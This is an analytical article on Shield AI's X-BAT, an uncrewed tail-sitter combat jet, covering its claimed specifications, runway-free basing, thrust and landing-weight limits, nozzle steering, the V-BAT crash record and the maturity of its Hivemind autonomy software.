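# The Shield AI X-BAT: a combat jet that takes off vertically and is flown by AI

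## What the X-BAT is and why anyone wants a combat jet without a runway

The X-BAT is an uncrewed combat jet that the American company Shield AI has been developing since 2024. It is a tail-sitter, meaning it takes off standing on its tail, tips over to fly level, and lands tail first. Vertical takeoff and landing (VTOL) appeals to air forces because it removes the need for a runway. Shield AI's autonomy software, Hivemind, will fly the jet instead of a human pilot. According to Newdick and Seck (2026), in *X-BAT VTOL “Fighter” Drone Nears First Flight*, by early December 2026 the company had built one full-size prototype and was running its engine at a test site in Kansas, but had not yet flown it.

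Shield AI was founded in 2015 and is based in San Diego. It became known for Hivemind and for the V-BAT, a small piston-engined drone that also takes off from its tail and has been used in the war in Ukraine. Fortune (2025) put the company's 2025 revenue at about $300 million and reported a target of $1 billion for 2028, which the X-BAT should help it reach. The X-BAT is a stealthy jet with a fighter's engine, which makes it very different from the V-BAT. The trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, in *Shield AI Develops X-BAT Vertical Takeoff Drone*, called the move "a big swing" into the territory of the established defence giants. The X-BAT's chief designer, Armor Harris, joined in 2024 from SpaceX, where he had worked on the vertical landing of the Falcon 9 rocket.

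The company unveiled the aircraft in Washington on the evening of 21 October 2025, to an audience of military leaders, elected officials and industry partners, according to Shield AI (2025). The guests saw a scale model (Breaking Defense, *Shield AI unveils X-BAT, a VTOL stealth loyal wingman drone*, 2025) and computer-rendered videos of X-BATs rising from upright trailers on aircraft carriers and remote islands (DefenseScoop, *Shield AI reveals VTOL autonomous fighter jet dubbed X-BAT*, 2025). Harris told the defence news site TWZ in *The Rise Of X-BAT* that his team had already run engines on the ground, tested a model in a wind tunnel, measured the radar reflection of another on a pole, and started testing structural parts.

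### The claimed specifications

Every figure in the table is a company claim. Most date from the unveiling, but the bay capacity and electrical power come from a joint announcement with the engine's maker, GE Aerospace (2026). The last column compares the figures with Shield AI's *X-BAT* product page as it stood after the company finished the prototype.

| Characteristic | Company claim | Position in late 2026 |
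|---|---|---|
| Length | 26 ft | No longer on the product page |
| Wingspan | 39 ft | Unchanged |
| Range with weapons | Over 2,000 nautical miles | Page now gives a combat radius of 1,000 nautical miles |
| Ceiling | Over 50,000 ft | Page now gives a cruise altitude of 45,000 ft |
| Manoeuvring load | Over 4 g | No longer on the product page |
| Weapons bays | Two internal, each for weapons up to the 2,000-pound class | Capacity announced in July 2026 |
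| Electrical power | 80 kW | Announced in July 2026 |
| Airframe life | 10 years | From Harris's 2025 interview; never on the product page |

Combat radius is how far an aircraft can go with weapons and still return, so a range of 2,000 nautical miles gives a radius of roughly 1,000. Harris told TWZ that the range assumes a weapons load, not an empty ferry flight. Molinelli (2025), in *Shield AI’s ambitious X-BAT, a VTOL Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, also notes this and calls the resulting 1,000 miles a "theoretical" strike range. That description is fair because exactly half the range leaves no fuel for searching, fighting or waiting to land, so a 1,000-mile radius works only if the true range is comfortably above 2,000. The company says the range is "more than" 2,000 but not how much more. It also has not said which weapons it assumed, and large missiles under the wings would add drag.

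The limit of about 4 g (a turn that presses on the airframe with four times the force of gravity) is deliberately low for a fighter. Harris contrasted the X-BAT with jets built for 9 g turns and described it as a long-range design that gets a lot of lift for little drag. The 80 kilowatts are for radar, sensors and jamming equipment.

Reports of the aircraft's speed conflict. Tirpak (2025), in *A New Kind of CCA?*, called the X-BAT supersonic and treated this as one of two things that set it apart from rival drones, but gave no number or source. Harris, in an interview published at the unveiling, agreed that it was a "high-subsonic cruise" aircraft, and Shield AI now lists a cruise speed of Mach 0.80, or four-fifths of the speed of sound. Janes, the defence publisher, reported that the manufacturer gives the dash speed (the most the jet can reach in a short burst) as "classified", so the company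 has neither confirmed nor denied that the jet can briefly go supersonic. Cruise speed matters more for the basing argument. At Mach 0.80 and 45,000 feet, a jet needs a little over two hours to cover 1,000 nautical miles.

### Changes of shape

The aircraft in the October 2025 pictures was a "cranked kite", a tailless design with a kite-shaped body and narrower outer wings set at a different angle. In April 2026, at the Sea-Air-Space convention near Washington, Shield AI showed a roughly half-size model with a straight, more sharply swept leading edge and an arrowhead outline. TWZ's *X-BAT Autonomous VTOL ‘Fighter’ Looks Dramatically Different* (2026) compared the new shape, which TWZ thought looked better suited to higher speeds, with Boeing's X-45C and China's GJ-11. Harris said only that the team had improved the design in response to test data.

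Shield AI presented the first full-scale prototype at its plant in Frisco, Texas, on 3 November 2026, the day Trevithick (2026) reported it in *Prototype X-BAT VTOL ‘Fighter’ Drone Unveiled*. The company then sent the aircraft by road to Newton, Kansas, for testing. Greet (2026), in *Shield AI Reveals First Full-Scale Prototype X-BAT VTOL Fighter Drone*, described it as around half the size of an F-35, the crewed American stealth fighter.

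Shield AI still publishes the original wingspan and radius for the redesigned X-BAT, but the original length is doubtful. *Meet the X-BAT* (Cook, 2026) still gave it as 26 feet on 30 September, five months after the redesign, but the company's page no longer lists it. Shield AI has listed storage dimensions of 40 by 14 by 6 feet both before and after the redesign, and a 26-foot aircraft with its wings folded should not need 40 feet. The trailer may account for the difference, or the jet may be longer than advertised. The page has also dropped the 4 g limit and the 50,000-foot ceiling, although a jet that cruises at 45,000 feet could well reach 50,000.

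Companies revise early designs, so none of this is necessarily suspicious, but it does mean the figures in the table are targets. Shield AI plans a second prototype, and its co-founder and president, Brandon Tseng, told Newdick and Seck that flight testing would bring further modifications.

### The argument against runways

Shield AI's case for the X-BAT rests mainly on a possible war with China in the western Pacific. The company argues, roughly, that the United States would lose more aircraft on the ground than in the air in such a war. China can hit the runways that fighters need and the tankers that refuel them in flight, but it would have more trouble hitting small, scattered sites. A jet that needs no runway and flies a long way without refuelling could therefore keep fighting after the big air bases had closed.

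The company relies most heavily on its claim about losses but offers the least evidence for it. Harris told TWZ that it holds in "all of our wargames", but he named no wargame and gave no ratio, so the comparison rests on the word of a company that is selling a runway-free jet. The weaker claim that the bases are in serious danger has outside support. In *A combat aircraft that doesn’t need vulnerable Western Pacific air bases* (2025), published in The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, the aerospace journalist Bill Sweetman takes it as given that China has equipped itself to smash the region's air bases at the start of a war. The US Air Force also appears to think its main bases are unsafe, because it has accepted the inconvenience of Agile Combat Employment, in which small units work from widely separated, sometimes primitive sites and move often so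 that an enemy's long-range missiles have no fixed target.

Neither Sweetman nor the doctrine gives the ratio of aircraft lost on the ground to aircraft lost in the air. The case for a runway-free jet probably doesn't depend on that ratio, because such a jet is worth having if ground losses are large. But the company's stronger claim, that ground losses exceed air losses, is not an established finding.

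Shield AI emphasizes range because it reduces a jet's dependence on tankers. A short-range fighter must either sit close to China, where missiles can strand it by cratering its runway even if they miss the aircraft, or sit farther back and rely on tankers, large aircraft that Harris says China is finding ways to threaten as well. To avoid both problems, a jet needs vertical takeoff so that it doesn't depend on a runway and long range so that it doesn't depend on tankers. Company officials say the X-BAT has twice the combat radius of an F-35. They have also suggested that it could launch from unexpected places to refuel other jets, though they told TWZ that this was "definitely not a primary mission".

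Even 1,000 nautical miles is short for the western Pacific. Guam, the main American base area there, is about 1,500 nautical miles from Taiwan, so an X-BAT could not fly from one to the other and back, but it could fly to Taiwan and land somewhere closer than Guam. The company plans to build several trailers for each jet and place them around the region in advance, so that a jet can take off from one site and land at another. The sites would have to be on ships or allied territory, and using allied territory would require the consent of governments that may not want to join a war.

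Outsiders most readily accept the argument for scattering the jets. Tirpak thought the X-BAT could suit Agile Combat Employment well, because it can use places that nobody associates with flying. Sweetman wrote in The Strategist that the concept could free allied airpower "to some degree" from its vulnerable bases. Shield AI's own claims have become more careful over the year. On an earlier version of its product page, under the heading "Launch From Anywhere", the company promised to eliminate dependency on traditional infrastructure. The heading is now "Launch From More Places", and the company says the jet doesn't depend on an intact runway. This claim is much easier to defend. It also covers spreading the jets around the edges of an ordinary air base so they can keep flying when its runway is full of holes, a more modest use that may turn out to be the common one.

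### The launch and recovery vehicle

A trailer, which Shield AI calls the launch and recovery vehicle, replaces the runway. It carries the X-BAT lying flat with its wings folded, and ground crews refuel and rearm the jet in that position. The trailer then tilts the aircraft upright for launch, and a built-in deflector sends the exhaust in a known direction. When the jet returns, it comes in beside the trailer, touches it and climbs into a latch. The X-BAT saves weight by having no landing gear and by starting its engine from an external battery pack.

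The drawback is that an X-BAT cannot land without a trailer. An enemy who destroys the trailers has in effect destroyed the runways, and a jet whose trailer is destroyed during its flight needs another within reach. For this reason, several trailers are planned for each aircraft. Harris admitted that building that many would be a production challenge in itself, and said the company would make them fairly cheap.

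Each trailer would also need a dedicated crew, according to a former BAE Systems engineer quoted in The Strategist. If each jet had three trailers (Shield AI has said only "multiple"), a modest force of 20 X-BATs would need 60 trailers and, by that estimate, 60 crews. Somebody would also have to deliver jet fuel and missiles repeatedly to each site in use without leading the enemy there. Company officials say that operators can do without hardened shelters and expensive base defences. That is true of any single clearing in the woods, but the depots that supply the clearings may still need such protection. The company has published no estimate of what a dispersed X-BAT unit would consume or how many vehicles it would need.

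Sweetman, who once sketched a smaller aircraft of the same kind, also worries about the roads. The X-BAT's trailer needs a ten-wheeled heavy tractor to pull it. He thinks that is fine for bringing airpower into a region but poor for moving around to avoid attack once there, given the roads in much of the Asia-Pacific. The BAE engineer adds that the blast from an afterburning engine pointed at the ground can knock over people and equipment across a wide radius. The X-BAT therefore can't launch from literally anywhere, because it needs a strong road beside an area of firm, clear ground considerably larger than the trailer's parking space.

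### Sixty jets on one ship

Launching from ships avoids the road problem, and the US Navy is the program's main sponsor. Harris gives the example of the LHA, a flat-decked amphibious assault ship from which the Marine Corps flies aircraft. He told TWZ that 60 X-BATs would fit on one. By his count, ten such ships would give the Navy ten more carriers, each able to control the sea within 1,000 nautical miles.

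Shield AI says that three X-BATs fit in the deck space of one older fighter, so 60 would take the space of 20 fighters. Based on the published storage dimensions, each folded jet covers 560 square feet, so 60 parked edge to edge would cover 33,600 square feet, or about three-quarters of an acre. Ten ships carrying 60 each would need 600 aircraft. The factory the company was planning in April 2026 would take four years to build that many, at 150 a year.

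But the figure of 60 counts only parked aircraft. It leaves no room for the helicopters, crewed jets and Marines that the ship is meant to carry, or for the trailers needed to move jets that have no wheels. Landing is the harder constraint, because every returning X-BAT needs a free trailer and arrives with most of its fuel gone. Shield AI has not published a turnaround time, but if each trailer could receive a jet and be ready for the next in ten minutes, five trailers would need two hours to bring in all 60. The exhaust could also throw debris across a cramped flight deck. The ship would have to store fuel and missiles for three times the usual number of jets, though the jets would be smaller. The figure of 60 seems to be the three-to-one ratio applied to a deck of 20 fighters, and no Navy figure supports it.

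The example also fits poorly with the rest of the argument, which began from the danger of concentrated targets. Sixty jets on one ship would be such a target. Harris's other suggestions, which fit better, were to put a few X-BATs on the Navy's small Littoral Combat Ships, on uncrewed vessels, and on cargo ships with a deck in place of the containers.

Sweetman reached a similar conclusion from his own study. The Pacific island chains have few sites for long runways but plenty of sheltered water, so he would put several X-BATs, a launch and recovery platform, fuel and munitions on a ship of well under 10,000 tonnes, perhaps the size of a fast ferry. The ship would serve as a base that can move before the enemy's missiles arrive, not as a warship. He adds that if the ship had a small catapult, the jet could do without its afterburner and use an engine better suited to long range, though he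 expects Shield AI to keep its current design for now.

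## How a jet takes off and lands on its tail

Without a catapult, which Sweetman suggested in The Strategist, the X-BAT's engine has to lift the aircraft's whole weight. That requires a thrust-to-weight ratio (engine thrust divided by aircraft weight) above one. Harris pointed out to TWZ that many fighters already exceed one in some configurations, though they still use a runway. The hard part is pointing the thrust at the ground and keeping the aircraft balanced on it.

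Other aircraft use extra machinery to take off and land vertically. The F-35B, the vertical-landing version of the F-35, swivels its rear nozzle downward and drives a large fan behind the cockpit. The V-22 Osprey tilts the two big rotors at its wingtips. Both aircraft stay level while hovering, so the crew sits upright and the aircraft lands on wheels, but both carry the weight of the extra parts for the whole flight. A tail-sitter has one engine fixed down the middle and tilts the entire aircraft. The Strategist called it the "simplest possible VTOL", which is right about the mechanical parts, but the control problem is harder.

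### One flight, from trailer to trailer

Once the jet is upright on its trailer, the engine lights its afterburner, which burns extra fuel in the exhaust for more thrust. The X-BAT rises on this thrust, without booster rockets. At first it moves too slowly for its wings to lift it or its control surfaces to steer it, so it steers by tilting its exhaust. As it gains speed, its wings begin to provide the lift, and it tips forward into level flight.

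To land, the X-BAT performs a maneuver pilots call a cobra, pulling its nose up to vertical while still moving forward so that its underside acts as a brake. It then descends on dry thrust, meaning without the afterburner. Harris admitted to TWZ that the company's video is "kind of idealized" about this part. Finally, the aircraft adds power to climb into the trailer's latch. The Aviationist (2026) reported that a July 2026 company video showed three deep slots in the trailer that match the aircraft's underside.

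### What the engine can lift

The X-BAT uses the F110-GE-129 engine, which also powers many F-16s and F-15s. According to TWZ, about 3,400 F110s exist, and Shield AI has obtained several used ones as well as new ones. GE Aviation's *F110-GE-129 turbofan engines* (2014) lists the engine in the 29,000-pound thrust class at sea level on a standard day. The Aviationist gives its thrust without the afterburner as 76.3 kilonewtons, or about 17,150 pounds.

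These two numbers limit what the aircraft can weigh. To take off vertically, it must weigh no more than its afterburning thrust. To land on dry thrust, it must first burn or drop any weight above that lower limit. None of the figures below comes from the company. The first two rows are upper bounds calculated from the engine's thrust. The last row uses The Strategist's estimate that the X-BAT's maximum takeoff weight is about half that of a late-model F-16, which can weigh 48,000 pounds.

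| Assumption | Takeoff weight | Dry landing weight | To burn or drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust just equals weight | 29,000 lb | 17,150 lb | 11,850 lb |
| Thrust exceeds weight by 10% | 26,400 lb | 15,600 lb | 10,800 lb |
| Estimated takeoff weight, 10% margin on landing | 24,000 lb | 15,600 lb | 8,400 lb |

The jet needs some spare thrust even when landing, because its last move is a climb into the latch. The real limits are probably lower still, because warm tropical air and inlet losses both reduce the engine's thrust.

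Harris says the jet can land with its internal weapons aboard, but he did not say the same of missiles carried under the wings. Two internal weapons of the 2,000-pound class would leave about 11,600 of the 15,600 pounds for the airframe, the engine and the remaining fuel. He described the first version as "pretty heavy to start", with weight to be cut later, so early aircraft may bring back less.

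The limits matter most when something goes wrong soon after launch. A conventional fighter with full tanks can land overweight on a long runway, at the risk of damaging its brakes and wheels. An X-BAT with full tanks is too heavy to land on dry thrust. Dropping 4,000 pounds of weapons would remove less than half of the 8,400 pounds it would need to shed (last row), and it would have to burn or dump the rest as fuel. It could in principle land on the afterburner it took off with, but Harris told TWZ that landing on dry thrust is important for "not melting things on the ground". If a fault leaves only a few minutes, the realistic choices may be to scorch the landing site or lose the aircraft, and a commander could accept losing it because nobody is aboard.

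### How it is meant to fly so far

Harris gave TWZ two reasons for the X-BAT's range. The first is a high lift-to-drag ratio, the pounds of lift an aircraft produces for each pound of drag. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so doubling the ratio halves the thrust needed. The second is that a big engine in a small aircraft lets it cruise high and fast. At 45,000 feet, the air is about a fifth as dense as at sea level, so there is less drag at a given speed. The engine's maximum thrust is also lower there, so an engine sized for vertical takeoff runs closer to the settings at which it is efficient.

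The standard formula for a jet's range makes it possible to check whether the claim is reasonable:

range = speed × (lift-to-drag ratio ÷ fuel consumption) × ln(starting weight ÷ final weight)

To cover 2,000 nautical miles at Mach 0.80, or about 460 knots, a jet that starts at 24,000 pounds and finishes at 15,600 would need a lift-to-drag ratio of about 9. The launch, climb and landing would raise that somewhat. This assumes the jet burns 0.9 pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust, which is plausible for an engine of this type but is not a published F110 figure. Airliners achieve lift-to-drag ratios of 17 or better. A tailless jet with a 39-foot span and its weapons inside could plausibly reach the required ratio, so the range looks like one of the less doubtful claims, at least without missiles under the wings.

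The same calculation gives an average fuel burn of about 1,900 pounds an hour. At that rate, a jet that had to return just after launch would take more than four hours to burn off 8,400 pounds. To land sooner, it would need to burn fuel much faster than in cruise or dump it.

### A 1990s nozzle with a harder job

The X-BAT steers in vertical flight with its Axisymmetric Vectoring Exhaust Nozzle (AVEN), a round nozzle that can tilt the exhaust in any direction. Tilting the exhaust by 10 degrees in a hover pushes the tail sideways with a force of about a sixth of the aircraft's weight. This rotates the aircraft, so its thrust points slightly off vertical and it starts to drift. The nozzle has to keep correcting, much as a hand moves to balance a broom, and a late correction makes the next error larger.

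Two weeks after the unveiling, GE Aerospace (2025) announced that its F110 engine with the AVEN nozzle would power the jet. At the unveiling, Harris had traced the nozzle to ACTIVE, an F-15 research programme of the 1990s, but *Initial Flight Test Evaluation of the F-15 ACTIVE Axisymmetric Vectoring Nozzle Performance* (Orme, Hathaway and Ferguson, 1998) shows that the programme's nozzle came from GE's rival, Pratt & Whitney. Shield AI was still working with both engine makers then, which may explain the mix-up.

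GE's nozzle flew on an F-16. GE Aerospace reports 95 flights, 135 flight hours and 73 hours of ground tests, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* also gives 95 flights. *The Life of AVEN* (Vallabhaneni, 2026), an article by a Shield AI propulsion engineer, gives 87 hours of ground tests, and neither company has explained the difference. For the X-BAT, engineers took the original hardware out of a warehouse, refurbished it and added new controls and software.

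The F-16 programme used the nozzle to control the aircraft when its nose pointed far above the direction of flight, where ordinary control surfaces become less effective. Zwerneman and Eller (1994), who worked on the programme at Lockheed, described a safety mode for takeoff and landing that centred the nozzle and returned control to the standard F-16 system. The X-BAT will depend on the nozzle in those phases. The programme also restricted its test manoeuvres to full dry thrust or more. The X-BAT must match its thrust to its weight to hover, so it will steer below full dry thrust when landing.

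The old flights are still useful evidence because the F-16's control system could use the nozzle at almost no airspeed. AVEN has therefore done something like the X-BAT's job, though only for short periods and at heights that left room to recover. Nobody had tested how quickly the nozzle could respond. Harris said in GE Aerospace's July 2026 announcement that vertical flight needs "fast gimbaling", or rapid swivelling, which the original programme never required. The companies are already redesigning the nozzle to be faster and lighter.

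A single nozzle on the centreline can push the tail in any direction, but it cannot stop the aircraft from spinning around its long axis. Earlier jet tail-sitters needed a separate control for this, and the companies do not explain in their accounts of AVEN what the X-BAT will use.

### Air, heat and stealth

A jet engine needs a steady flow of clean air, but as the nose rises in the cobra, the airframe can block the flow to the inlet and choke the engine just when the jet begins to depend on thrust alone. Harris told TWZ that this was "one of the trickiest things with the design". To prevent it, Shield AI chooses a flight path that never blocks the inlet and adds a second inlet on the aircraft's back, under a panel that opens only for vertical flight.

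Near the ground, the engine can also take in its own hot exhaust, which reduces thrust. The trailer's deflector guards against this at launch. On landing, it helps that the jet approaches from the side and leans slightly into the oncoming air. Company officials told TWZ that exhaust ingestion did not worry them much, partly because the F110 resists stalling. But gusts and nearby structures can send exhaust in unexpected directions, and hover tests near the trailer will show whether the officials are right.

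The exhaust is hottest at launch, when the afterburner is on, but the deflector takes the blast. Without the afterburner, the exhaust is cooler but still hot enough that the surface under the approach path matters. The companies have not published temperatures for the ground or a ship's deck.

The nozzle also makes the aircraft less stealthy. Designers of stealthy aircraft often flatten the exhaust and bury it in the airframe, which hides hot metal and reduces radar reflections from behind. Vallabhaneni explains that flat vectoring nozzles usually tilt the thrust in only one plane, but a tail-sitter needs to tilt it in every direction. Harris accepted that the X-BAT could not have an exhaust shaped like the B-2 bomber's. According to TWZ, the current nozzle has no stealth features, and the companies intend to add them after prototype testing. Any claim about the complete aircraft's radar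 signature therefore depends on a nozzle that has not yet been built.

### The Ryan X-13

Greet traces the idea of a tail-sitter back to Nikola Tesla. The United States tried several in the 1950s. The Convair XFY-1 "Pogo", a Navy propeller aircraft, was almost impossible to fly. The jet-powered Ryan X-13 did much better. According to The Strategist, it made dozens of transitions between vertical and level flight from mid-1957 to early 1958, operating from a trailer much like the X-BAT's. In July 1957 it flew from the shore of the Pentagon's marina.

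The X-13 proved that a jet could take off vertically from a trailer, fly level and return to it. It could not carry a useful load, because the engines of the day produced too little thrust for their weight to lift much more than the aircraft and a small amount of fuel. Landing was also demanding for the pilot, who had to catch a wire with the aircraft while lying on his back.

Shield AI argues that a modern engine solves the first problem and software solves the second. The thrust figures strongly support the engine claim. But the X-13 had no weapons bays, stealthy shape or afterburner, so its success is little evidence that a much heavier jet can overcome its inlet and heat problems. The company cites its own V-BAT as evidence for the software claim.

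### The V-BAT's record

The V-BAT, a much smaller tail-sitter, has its propeller inside a ring and carries up to about 18 kilograms, according to UK Defence Journal (2026). Shield AI is drawing on its experience with the V-BAT's guidance and control for the X-BAT. The company told the Indian government in April 2025 that the X-BAT would probably use the same flight controls, according to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2026).

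That investigation found that Shield AI had lost more than 50 of the roughly 200 upgraded V-BATs in its own fleet to crashes over 18 months of testing and training. In February 2026 the company paused flights for several weeks to look for the causes of a series of mishaps. It defended its safety record, citing 18,000 flight hours since 2019 and only 10 mishaps among customers since early 2025. A former product manager has alleged that the company altered mishap reports to make the drone look better. Shield AI says his claims lack merit.

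Losing a quarter of a fleet is a poor record, even for a test fleet that a company flies hard. Its relevance to the X-BAT depends on how many of the drones crashed because of their guidance rather than, say, engine trouble. Reuters did not break down the crashes by cause or report how many happened on landing.

In April 2024 a V-BAT's propeller partially amputated three fingers of a US Navy sailor who was helping it land, according to DroneXL (2026). Shield AI responded by adding new landing gear and warning stickers, and changed the drone so that nobody had to help it launch or land. Brandon Tseng told Forbes that it had "a perfect record of no injuries when following trained procedures", as quoted in eWeek's *Shield AI’s $12.7B Rise Faces Questions Over Drone Crashes, Severed Fingers*. In May 2026 a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official during an exercise off Texas.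 The company again blamed a breach of procedure, without saying what the breach was, while Romania's defence ministry said it was too early to assign fault.

The second injury suggests that the changes made after the first were not enough. With the X-BAT's latch, nobody should need to touch the jet as it lands, which removes the cause of the 2024 accident. Crews will still work around the trailer, though, and a fighter engine can hurt people from much farther away than a small propeller can.

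### The tests so far and the next ones

Shield AI used wind-tunnel tests before the unveiling to check its computer models of the airflow. Harris said the tests showed that the design could go from level to vertical and back. Those tests came before the change of shape, but the company was still running wind-tunnel tests in June 2026 and reported thousands of test conditions. Wind-tunnel tests can show that air reaches the inlet at each angle, but not how a running engine and a moving nozzle behave together during the manoeuvre.

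The company has also measured a full-size radar model in a test chamber and loaded a wing to check its strength. It has not published the radar results, and Harris said only that the jet was "significantly more survivable" than rival combat drones.

The F110 first ran for the programme in March 2026. In July the companies announced that they had started the engine with AVEN attached and moved the nozzle through set sequences at GE's site in Peebles, Ohio. This is good evidence that the old hardware works with a current engine and new controls. GE Aerospace did not say how fast the nozzle moved, the figure that matters most for hovering.

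Brandon Tseng told Newdick and Seck about the December engine runs in Kansas but did not say whether the jet was lying flat or standing up. In April, officials told TWZ that the plan was to run the prototype's engine in both positions while the trailer held the aircraft, then hang the aircraft from a very large crane. The crane can catch the jet if it loses its balance, so engineers can test the steering near the ground and the trailer. It can also carry some of the weight, so the cable must be slack for a tethered hover to prove that the engine can lift the whole aircraft.

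Shield AI now expects the first untethered flight in February or March 2027. Tseng said he would be happy with "two inches off the ground" at first, then six. Officials "fully expect to lose one" of the prototypes in testing, because they think a programme with no failures is moving too slowly. In the free flights described in April, the jet stays upright as it leaves the trailer, moves around and reattaches. Those flights would test the launch, hover and capture. The tip into level flight and the cobra would be tested later.

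## Whether software can fly it alone, and how it differs from a collaborative combat aircraft

Besides hovering the jet beside a trailer, the X-BAT's software would have to navigate for hours on a combat mission, perhaps without GPS or radio contact, find a target and work out whether its orders allow an attack. Shield AI says its Hivemind software will do all of this. Hivemind has already flown several jets, but in supervised tests with much narrower tasks.

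### What Hivemind does

An ordinary autopilot follows a preplanned route, while Hivemind takes a goal, works out a route and changes it when something gets in the way. Shield AI (2026) said in a June release that the software can also carry out tactics with other drones and crewed aircraft.

The US Air Force divides autonomy into two layers. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft safe and under control, while mission autonomy determines where it goes and what it does there. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, an Air Force officer called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat". Shield AI's Hivemind supplies only the mission layer on the Air Force's drones, but the company is responsible for both layers on the X-BAT, including the vertical landing.

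Harris described a typical mission to TWZ. An operator uses radio links, some of which reach beyond the horizon, to assign the jet a zone and a task. The jet flies there, does the task and reports what it finds. If the links fail, it continues under its last instructions and its rules of engagement, which set out what it may attack. Harris called the system "more advanced than anything else in the world" in this respect.

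A jet's orders can become dangerously out of date once it loses contact. It would not receive word of a ceasefire, or of a friendly ship entering its zone. A time limit on the orders would reduce this risk, but an enemy could then end the mission by jamming the radio for long enough. Harris did not say how long an X-BAT would keep going without contact or what would make it turn back.

GPS signals are also easy to jam. Harris says the X-BAT will work without them from launch to recovery by combining several technologies, which he did not name. Such systems usually start from inertial navigation, in which sensors measure every acceleration and turn and a computer adds them up to estimate the position. The errors build up, typically by about one nautical mile per hour in a good aircraft system, so the estimate could be off by four nautical miles at the end of a full-range mission, which lasts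 more than four hours. Star sightings can correct the estimate, as can cameras that match the ground to stored maps, but the open Pacific has few landmarks. If the trailer is on a ship, it may also have moved since launch.

Harris cites the V-BAT, which doesn't rely on GPS, and attributes its success in Ukraine partly to that. Evidence from a real war is better than a range test, but the V-BAT is much slower than the X-BAT and has had plenty of land to navigate by in Ukraine.

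### The flight record

Hivemind's hardest flying so far was probably on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test experimental controls. In December 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began flying it with software from several teams, including Shield AI. In September 2023 the X-62A fought practice dogfights in California against a human-piloted F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. DARPA did not publish who won, but it said the safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over during the dogfights. The tests showed that software can fly a fighter in a close-range dogfight. The software did not have to search a large area, tell an enemy from a bystander or fire a real weapon.

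Hivemind's task on the MQ-20, an uncrewed jet made by General Atomics, was closer to the X-BAT's. By October 2025, Shield AI had released a video of Hivemind flying the jet on a combat air patrol, which means guarding an area against intruders. In February, Shield AI (2026) listed the MQ-20 among its test programmes but gave no date or result, so it is hard to tell how much of the patrol the software carried out without help.

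In a Navy test on 5 August 2025, Shield AI flew two BQM-177As, target drones that imitate anti-ship missiles, at the Point Mugu range in California. According to Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025), one drone tested a layer of software that turns high-level commands into control movements, and the other added some autonomous behaviours, which the Navy did not describe. The Navy planned a second test in which operators would direct up to two drones at once. The August flights show that Shield AI can put its software on a small, fast jet, and they give the Navy a cheap way to try out autonomy before the aircraft it is intended for exists. But a target drone has no weapons to manage and handles very differently from an X-BAT.

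The most recent of the four aircraft is Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the Air Force's new combat drones, though press accounts disagree about which drone it was. Tirpak correctly wrote that Hivemind was on the YFQ-44A but called it a General Atomics aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* pairs Shield AI with Anduril's YFQ-44 and RTX Collins with General Atomics' YFQ-42. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026) confirms that its jet flew with Collins's Sidekick software.

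Hivemind flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A over the Mojave Desert on 24 February 2026. The jet took off and flew to a set point before Hivemind was switched on. Hivemind completed a series of test tasks, then Anduril's software, Lattice, took over, repeated them and landed the jet. Shield AI's *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test* (2026) lists handling new instructions in mid-mission and "initial operational behaviours" among the tasks. The flight showed that Hivemind can work on another company's combat jet, but the tasks were elementary and did not include takeoff or landing.

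Shield AI also claims that it can now move Hivemind to new aircraft quickly. The company said in October that Honeywell Aerospace had used the software to reach autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill, 2026, *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*). That speed would save time on the X-BAT, but it is little evidence of how well the software would fight.

### Is the claim of lone operation premature?

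Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, of the Washington think tank CSIS, doubt that anybody has the kind of autonomy Harris describes. Their paper *Defining Autonomy* would require a machine, given only a goal, to plan its route, navigate without GPS, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. "Despite the marketing noise", they write, nobody has fielded a machine that does all of this. They think Russia has come closest, with a drone called the V2U. They do not single out Shield AI, but their description closely matches the mission Harris has in mind for the X-BAT.

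Part of Shield AI's answer is that its best work is classified. Harris told TWZ that the X-BAT builds on autonomy developed for "big jet programs" that the company can't discuss. He also said that the company trains its software on substitute aircraft and in simulation, so training doesn't have to wait for the X-BAT to fly. He expects early faults because, in his experience of Ukraine, no system works well on its first day. He thinks the side that updates its software fastest will have the advantage.

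The classified work may be impressive, but outsiders cannot assess it. The other two points are reasonable as a development plan, and Shield AI does not need finished software for an aircraft that is still years from service. But they do not support Harris's claim to be ahead of the world already. In the public record, no Hivemind-flown jet has gone out alone, lost its radio link, found a target and come back. The critics are right that the claim is premature, though nothing in the tests suggests the goal is unachievable.

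### What a collaborative combat aircraft is

A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet designed to fight alongside crewed fighters. It can carry extra missiles, scout ahead or take risks that a commander would not take with a pilot. The name also refers to the Air Force programme that buys these jets. The programme's first batch, Increment 1, consists of the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A (the Y marks a prototype). According to DefenseScoop, the YFQ-42A had its first flight test in August 2025 and the YFQ-44A had its first in October 2025.

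The Air Force ordered both jets into production in June 2026. It wants more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It buys the software separately, under common technical standards that should let any approved supplier's program run on either jet.

Shield AI's production contract is for that software, not the X-BAT. The Air Force put six companies in a pool from which it can buy licences over six years. It then gave three of them, Shield AI, Collins and Anduril, funded options for the first of two six-month competitive phases. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027, and will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets its users' needs. In February, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force was not considering Anduril's Lattice software for Increment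 1. But by June, Anduril's in-house software was competing with Shield AI's Hivemind, which had been tested on Anduril's jet.

The contract is a serious endorsement, but for a different job from the X-BAT's. Shield AI said it would work on several aircraft operating together "under human supervision", and the Air Force calls its CCAs semi-autonomous.

### How the X-BAT compares

The table compares Shield AI's targets for the X-BAT with what is public about the two CCAs. The CCAs' combat radius comes from a chart the Air Force released in May 2025.

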